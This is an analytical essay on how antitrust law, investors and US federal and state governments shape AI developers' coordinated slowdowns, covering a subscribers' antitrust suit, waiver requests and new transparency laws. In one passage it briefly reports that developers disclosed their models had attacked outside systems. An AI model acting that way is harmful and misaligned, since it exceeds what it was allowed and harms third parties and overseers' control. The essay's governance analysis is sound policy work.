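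The two developers with the highest overall grades were also the two that publicly gave something up, as we would expect if restraint depends on a developer's own governance. If it depends on joint governance, Google DeepMind, the third well-governed developer, should have responded with some restraint of its own, but there is no public sign that it did. Google's governance grade was only a C−, however, so it may not be well governed in the relevant sense.

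The companies' positions in the race explain the pattern about as well. Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. A leader can delay a model for a month and still be ahead, whereas Google would fall further behind. Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed that their models had attacked outside systems, which gave them their own reasons to stop and fix the problems. But Meta had disclosed a similar breach without announcing a pause, so such incidents weren't enough on their own to cause one.

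In his November essay, Amodei turned from persuading companies to proposing laws. He set out five principles for American legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely
- pacing the frontier as a whole

Anthropic and some of its rivals already do most of the first three, at least in part. The speed limits would go further than both the accord and the reported plans for the standards body, because even a company as open and well run as Anthropic might have to slow down. Amodei described Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. But he rejected a complete pause, partly because he feared that an authoritarian state would build the most powerful AI first.

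## How competition law, investors and governments affect restraint

American competition law can punish developers for slowing down together, even though each may lawfully slow down alone. The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output "per se", without asking whether the agreement had a good purpose or did any harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which asks whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

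A joint slowdown looks like a restriction on output, because the companies agree to supply new models later than they otherwise would. A court could therefore condemn it without considering whether it made a disaster less likely. The court might instead apply the rule of reason, as courts sometimes do when an arrangement is unfamiliar or a product couldn't exist without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, must agree on rules before they can sell tickets to a match.

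Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price because it thought cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that the rule "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", as quoted in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). The argument for pacing AI is similar, so it might fail too. Developers might do better to argue that shared safety measures give customers a more reliable product.

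### From shared tests to joint pauses

Felstead applies these rules to a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones, and other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work. They resume only after they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on why the other developers pause.

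| Version | Why the others pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, if there is no hidden agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Considerable, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None under antitrust law |

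The mutual auditor resembles the neutral inspector proposed in arms-control research for rivals who don't trust each other. Its legal position is stronger because it uses objective tests and no developer decides when another must stop. But one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

Most of the cooperation developers have tried so far is legally safer. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports would probably survive a legal challenge. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also says that exchanging technical details of specific threats carries less risk, and that discussing release dates, training investment and the pace of development is much closer to being unlawful. Access to unreleased models falls in between, because a tester may learn a rival's commercial plans. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoided this problem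 in 2025 by testing only released models.

US antitrust law already gives common standards some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to standards bodies and research joint ventures. Those that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning, might qualify. But the act's protection for joint ventures doesn't cover agreements that restrict the sale of their members' products. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

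OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it. This is the promise that comes closest to joint governance, but it is also one of the legally riskiest to carry out. OpenAI could stop competing by its own decision, but the other project would have to accept its help, and Felstead argues that the arrangement could then become an illegal agreement.

The law also makes the evidence on restraint harder to interpret. When OpenAI paused training in 2026, it discussed its own safeguards and didn't mention competitors, which fits the own-governance hypothesis. But a company that had slowed down partly because it expected a rival to do the same would have good legal reasons not to mention the rival. Public statements therefore probably understate how much developers' restraint depends on their rivals.

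### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. The plaintiffs claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, which largely took shape on September 12, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They trace the coordination back to the employees' statement in July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

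The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. According to the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court's engineering decision gives that argument some weight. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

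The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Altman's promise to admit evaluators didn't depend on what anyone else did. The private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might provide better evidence if the plaintiffs can get records. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, and Google's frequent releases that autumn don't help their case.

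SpaceXAI tried to separate its case from the others and move it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*) reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to let the company split off. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had broken the law. Such claims can fail before trial, as one did in a different case that ChatGPT users brought over Microsoft's insistence that OpenAI use only its cloud computing. A California judge threw out the antitrust claim in that case (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

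Even an unsuccessful lawsuit may discourage cooperation. Meta was the only one of the five large American developers not sued in this case, and its chief executive had rejected industry-wide coordination. In an assurance game, developers benefit from telling each other that they will hold back if others do. But the plaintiffs are using such public statements as evidence, so antitrust law gives developers a reason not to make them.

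### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay, which asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if officials didn't take part. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws to start giving the public confidence in their safety.

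Both could be right, because they were talking about different things. OpenAI needs no waiver to admit outside evaluators, because it can do so without any agreement with Anthropic. But Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says Amodei's request covers discussing joint limits on the pace of development, where the legal risk is greatest. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also thinks developers have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

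The request seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine safety cooperation didn't need an exemption because the law didn't forbid it.

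Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, was more open to guidance. On September 17 he said that the government was considering an update to its rules on sharing information about cyberattacks, and that any leading developer with a concern could have a meeting. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that none had yet asked for one. The existing rules, from 2014, reassure companies that share technical details of attacks, but they would not obviously protect an agreement on how fast to train models.

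In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts whether companies that agreed to slow down for safety should get special protection. Most of the experts quoted rejected a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would respond to a specific plan. One thought a standards body could work under existing law. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe.

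The experts disagreed more about whether safety can count in a developer's favour at all. One would let courts weigh the whole arrangement under the rule of reason. Another objected that this invites courts to weigh lost competition against benefits unrelated to competition. That expert argued that the engineering decision may forbid this and that antitrust agencies aren't qualified to judge such benefits. The Chamber doesn't give the number of respondents, so its article is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

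Guidance would leave a large gap because private plaintiffs could still sue, and courts might find it persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it. There is also little general guidance to build on. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. They were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines offered a safe zone to partners with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, and to joint research that had at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that either limit would have helped the leading AI developers.

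### Whether safety cooperation protects the leaders

Many critics think the largest companies want to use safety rules against their competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Some smaller technology companies share the worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

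The newsletter AI Central points out that a company that helps set the threshold for a safety test can influence whether and when a rival's model passes. It also discusses Project Glasswing, Anthropic's group for finding security flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only members can use. An article in ProMarket argued that this exclusive access might break the Sherman Act, and that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify limiting access.

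A shared speed limit could protect the leaders even if every test was fair. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and both halve their speed. The capability gap stays the same, but the follower now needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level. If only the leader slows down, the follower catches up. A limit on everyone is therefore much more plausibly protectionist than one that applies only to the most capable models.

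In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* addressed the cost of compliance by proposing federal rules that would apply only to large developers. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up that earned $50 million and spent $100 million on research would be exempt. This protects small companies, but it doesn't help a challenger that grows large enough to threaten the leaders, because it would then come under the same rules.

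OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited airlines as an example of competitors that help each other with safety. The comparison works well for sharing information about accidents but poorly for pacing, since airlines can learn from a crash without agreeing on how many flights to offer. The objection is therefore strongest against a private agreement on speed. Shared tests and outside audits are easier to defend if the companies they affect don't control them.

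The joint-governance hypothesis predicts that a few leading companies would cooperate closely with each other and keep their distance from the rest, explaining that the others weren't trustworthy enough. That pattern looks suspicious to an antitrust lawyer. The companies could reduce the suspicion by publishing their membership conditions and admitting any developer that met them. Mondaq advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, keep making commercial decisions independently and consider whom the arrangement might exclude.

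### How investors reward or punish restraint

Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public during the same months in which it called for a slowdown.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| June | Confidentially filed a draft of its share prospectus, according to EIN Presswire (2026) |
| September 12 | Amodei called on the industry to slow down |
| November 10 | Said in an amended filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress |
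| November 19 | Its shares began trading |
| November 30 | Amodei announced a delay in training the next model |

People who bought shares on the first day could not have known about the delay until 11 days later. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarming investors, or its safety concerns may have become serious only after that first day. We can't tell which from the dates. The call for an industry-wide slowdown carried less commercial risk, because a leader that slows down along with its rivals can keep its lead.

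Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they can sell their shares. At a valuation of about $2 trillion, a 5 percent fall in the share price would erase $100 billion, more than the $81.3 billion the company raised. If investors came to fear an expensive accident more than a delayed model release, the threat of a sell-off would favour restraint.

A stock-market listing can also make promises more believable. Shareholders can sue an American company that misleads them about something important, so announcing a pause and secretly continuing would be riskier for a listed company than for a private one. Rivals benefit from this accountability even though it exists to protect investors. However, a cautious company may respond by making its promises vague.

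OpenAI's large operating losses give it more reason to worry about money. It also has to consider Microsoft, a major shareholder. AI Central reports that Microsoft shares in OpenAI's revenue until 2030 and has rights to its technology until 2032. If OpenAI sold shares to the public, a pause just before the sale would be especially expensive. The two pauses in 2026 show that companies can sometimes exercise restraint despite losses and impatient investors, at least for a few weeks.

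Owners with stakes in several developers have less to gain from a race between them. An investor with 10 percent of each of two companies neither gains nor loses if $1 billion of profit moves from one to the other. Alphabet, Google's parent, is partly in this position because it owns all of Google DeepMind and some of Anthropic. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded about $28.7 billion in paper gains related to AI. Such ties could make Google more relaxed about a slowdown than its governance would suggest, though its releases that autumn show little sign of this. The ties also give antitrust officials another reason to distrust cooperation between Google and Anthropic.

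### Washington and the states

The federal government has mostly encouraged speed. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. His administration wants American developers to stay ahead of China, and Republicans in Congress have largely followed him. A developer that slows down therefore can't expect the federal government to slow its rivals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) welcomed Trump's December 2025 executive order against the "patchwork" of state AI laws.

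The White House has still accepted some oversight through a voluntary accord with six companies. Anthropic wants much more. Its June proposal would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this to aviation officials' power to ground an unsafe aircraft. A company that pauses to obey the law doesn't violate antitrust rules, so such a power would remove the legal obstacle to a slowdown. Careful developers also wouldn't have to trust careless ones.

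Three states have made some safety practices compulsory for the largest developers. The details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
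| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

Anthropic supported all three laws, but Amodei now argues that transparency is no longer enough. None of the laws limits how fast a company develops AI. Anthropic has said that Congress should override state laws on these risks only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

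### Compulsory transparency as a test

These laws could provide better evidence on the joint-governance hypothesis than anything the companies do voluntarily, because they apply to willing and unwilling developers alike. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, may have been more careful before they joined. As with the White House accord, the hypothesis would gain support if SpaceXAI's rivals started to cooperate with it as it became more open. If SpaceXAI became more careful but its rivals treated it as before, that would fit the own-governance hypothesis better.

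California's law has had little visible effect of this kind so far. SpaceXAI's safety grade fell during the law's first months, and its American rivals still aren't known to exchange safety information with it. A published framework may not be enough to win a rival's trust. The audits in Illinois will be a stronger test because an outsider will check what the company says.

The timing will make it hard to tell what caused any change in developers' behavior. The New York and Illinois laws take effect within about a day of the White House accord's first deadline, and the new standards body may start soon afterwards. If SpaceXAI's relations with its rivals improve in 2027, any of these could be the reason. The laws also begin to apply to all five American developers at the same time, which leaves only the Chinese companies for comparison, and they differ in too many other ways.

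It is also hard to use the laws to tell whether joint governance or similarity better explains cooperation, because they make developers both more transparent and more alike. A federal law that cancelled the states' requirements without replacing them would provide better evidence. If the American developers all became equally secretive and kept cooperating, similarity would be the better explanation, whereas if they stopped cooperating, joint governance would be.

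The effect of these laws on restraint also depends on what developers must disclose. New York requires developers to report a serious safety incident within three days, but a training run that breaks a promise to slow down isn't a safety incident. A company could meet every deadline in all three states while its rivals took months to discover that it hadn't slowed down.
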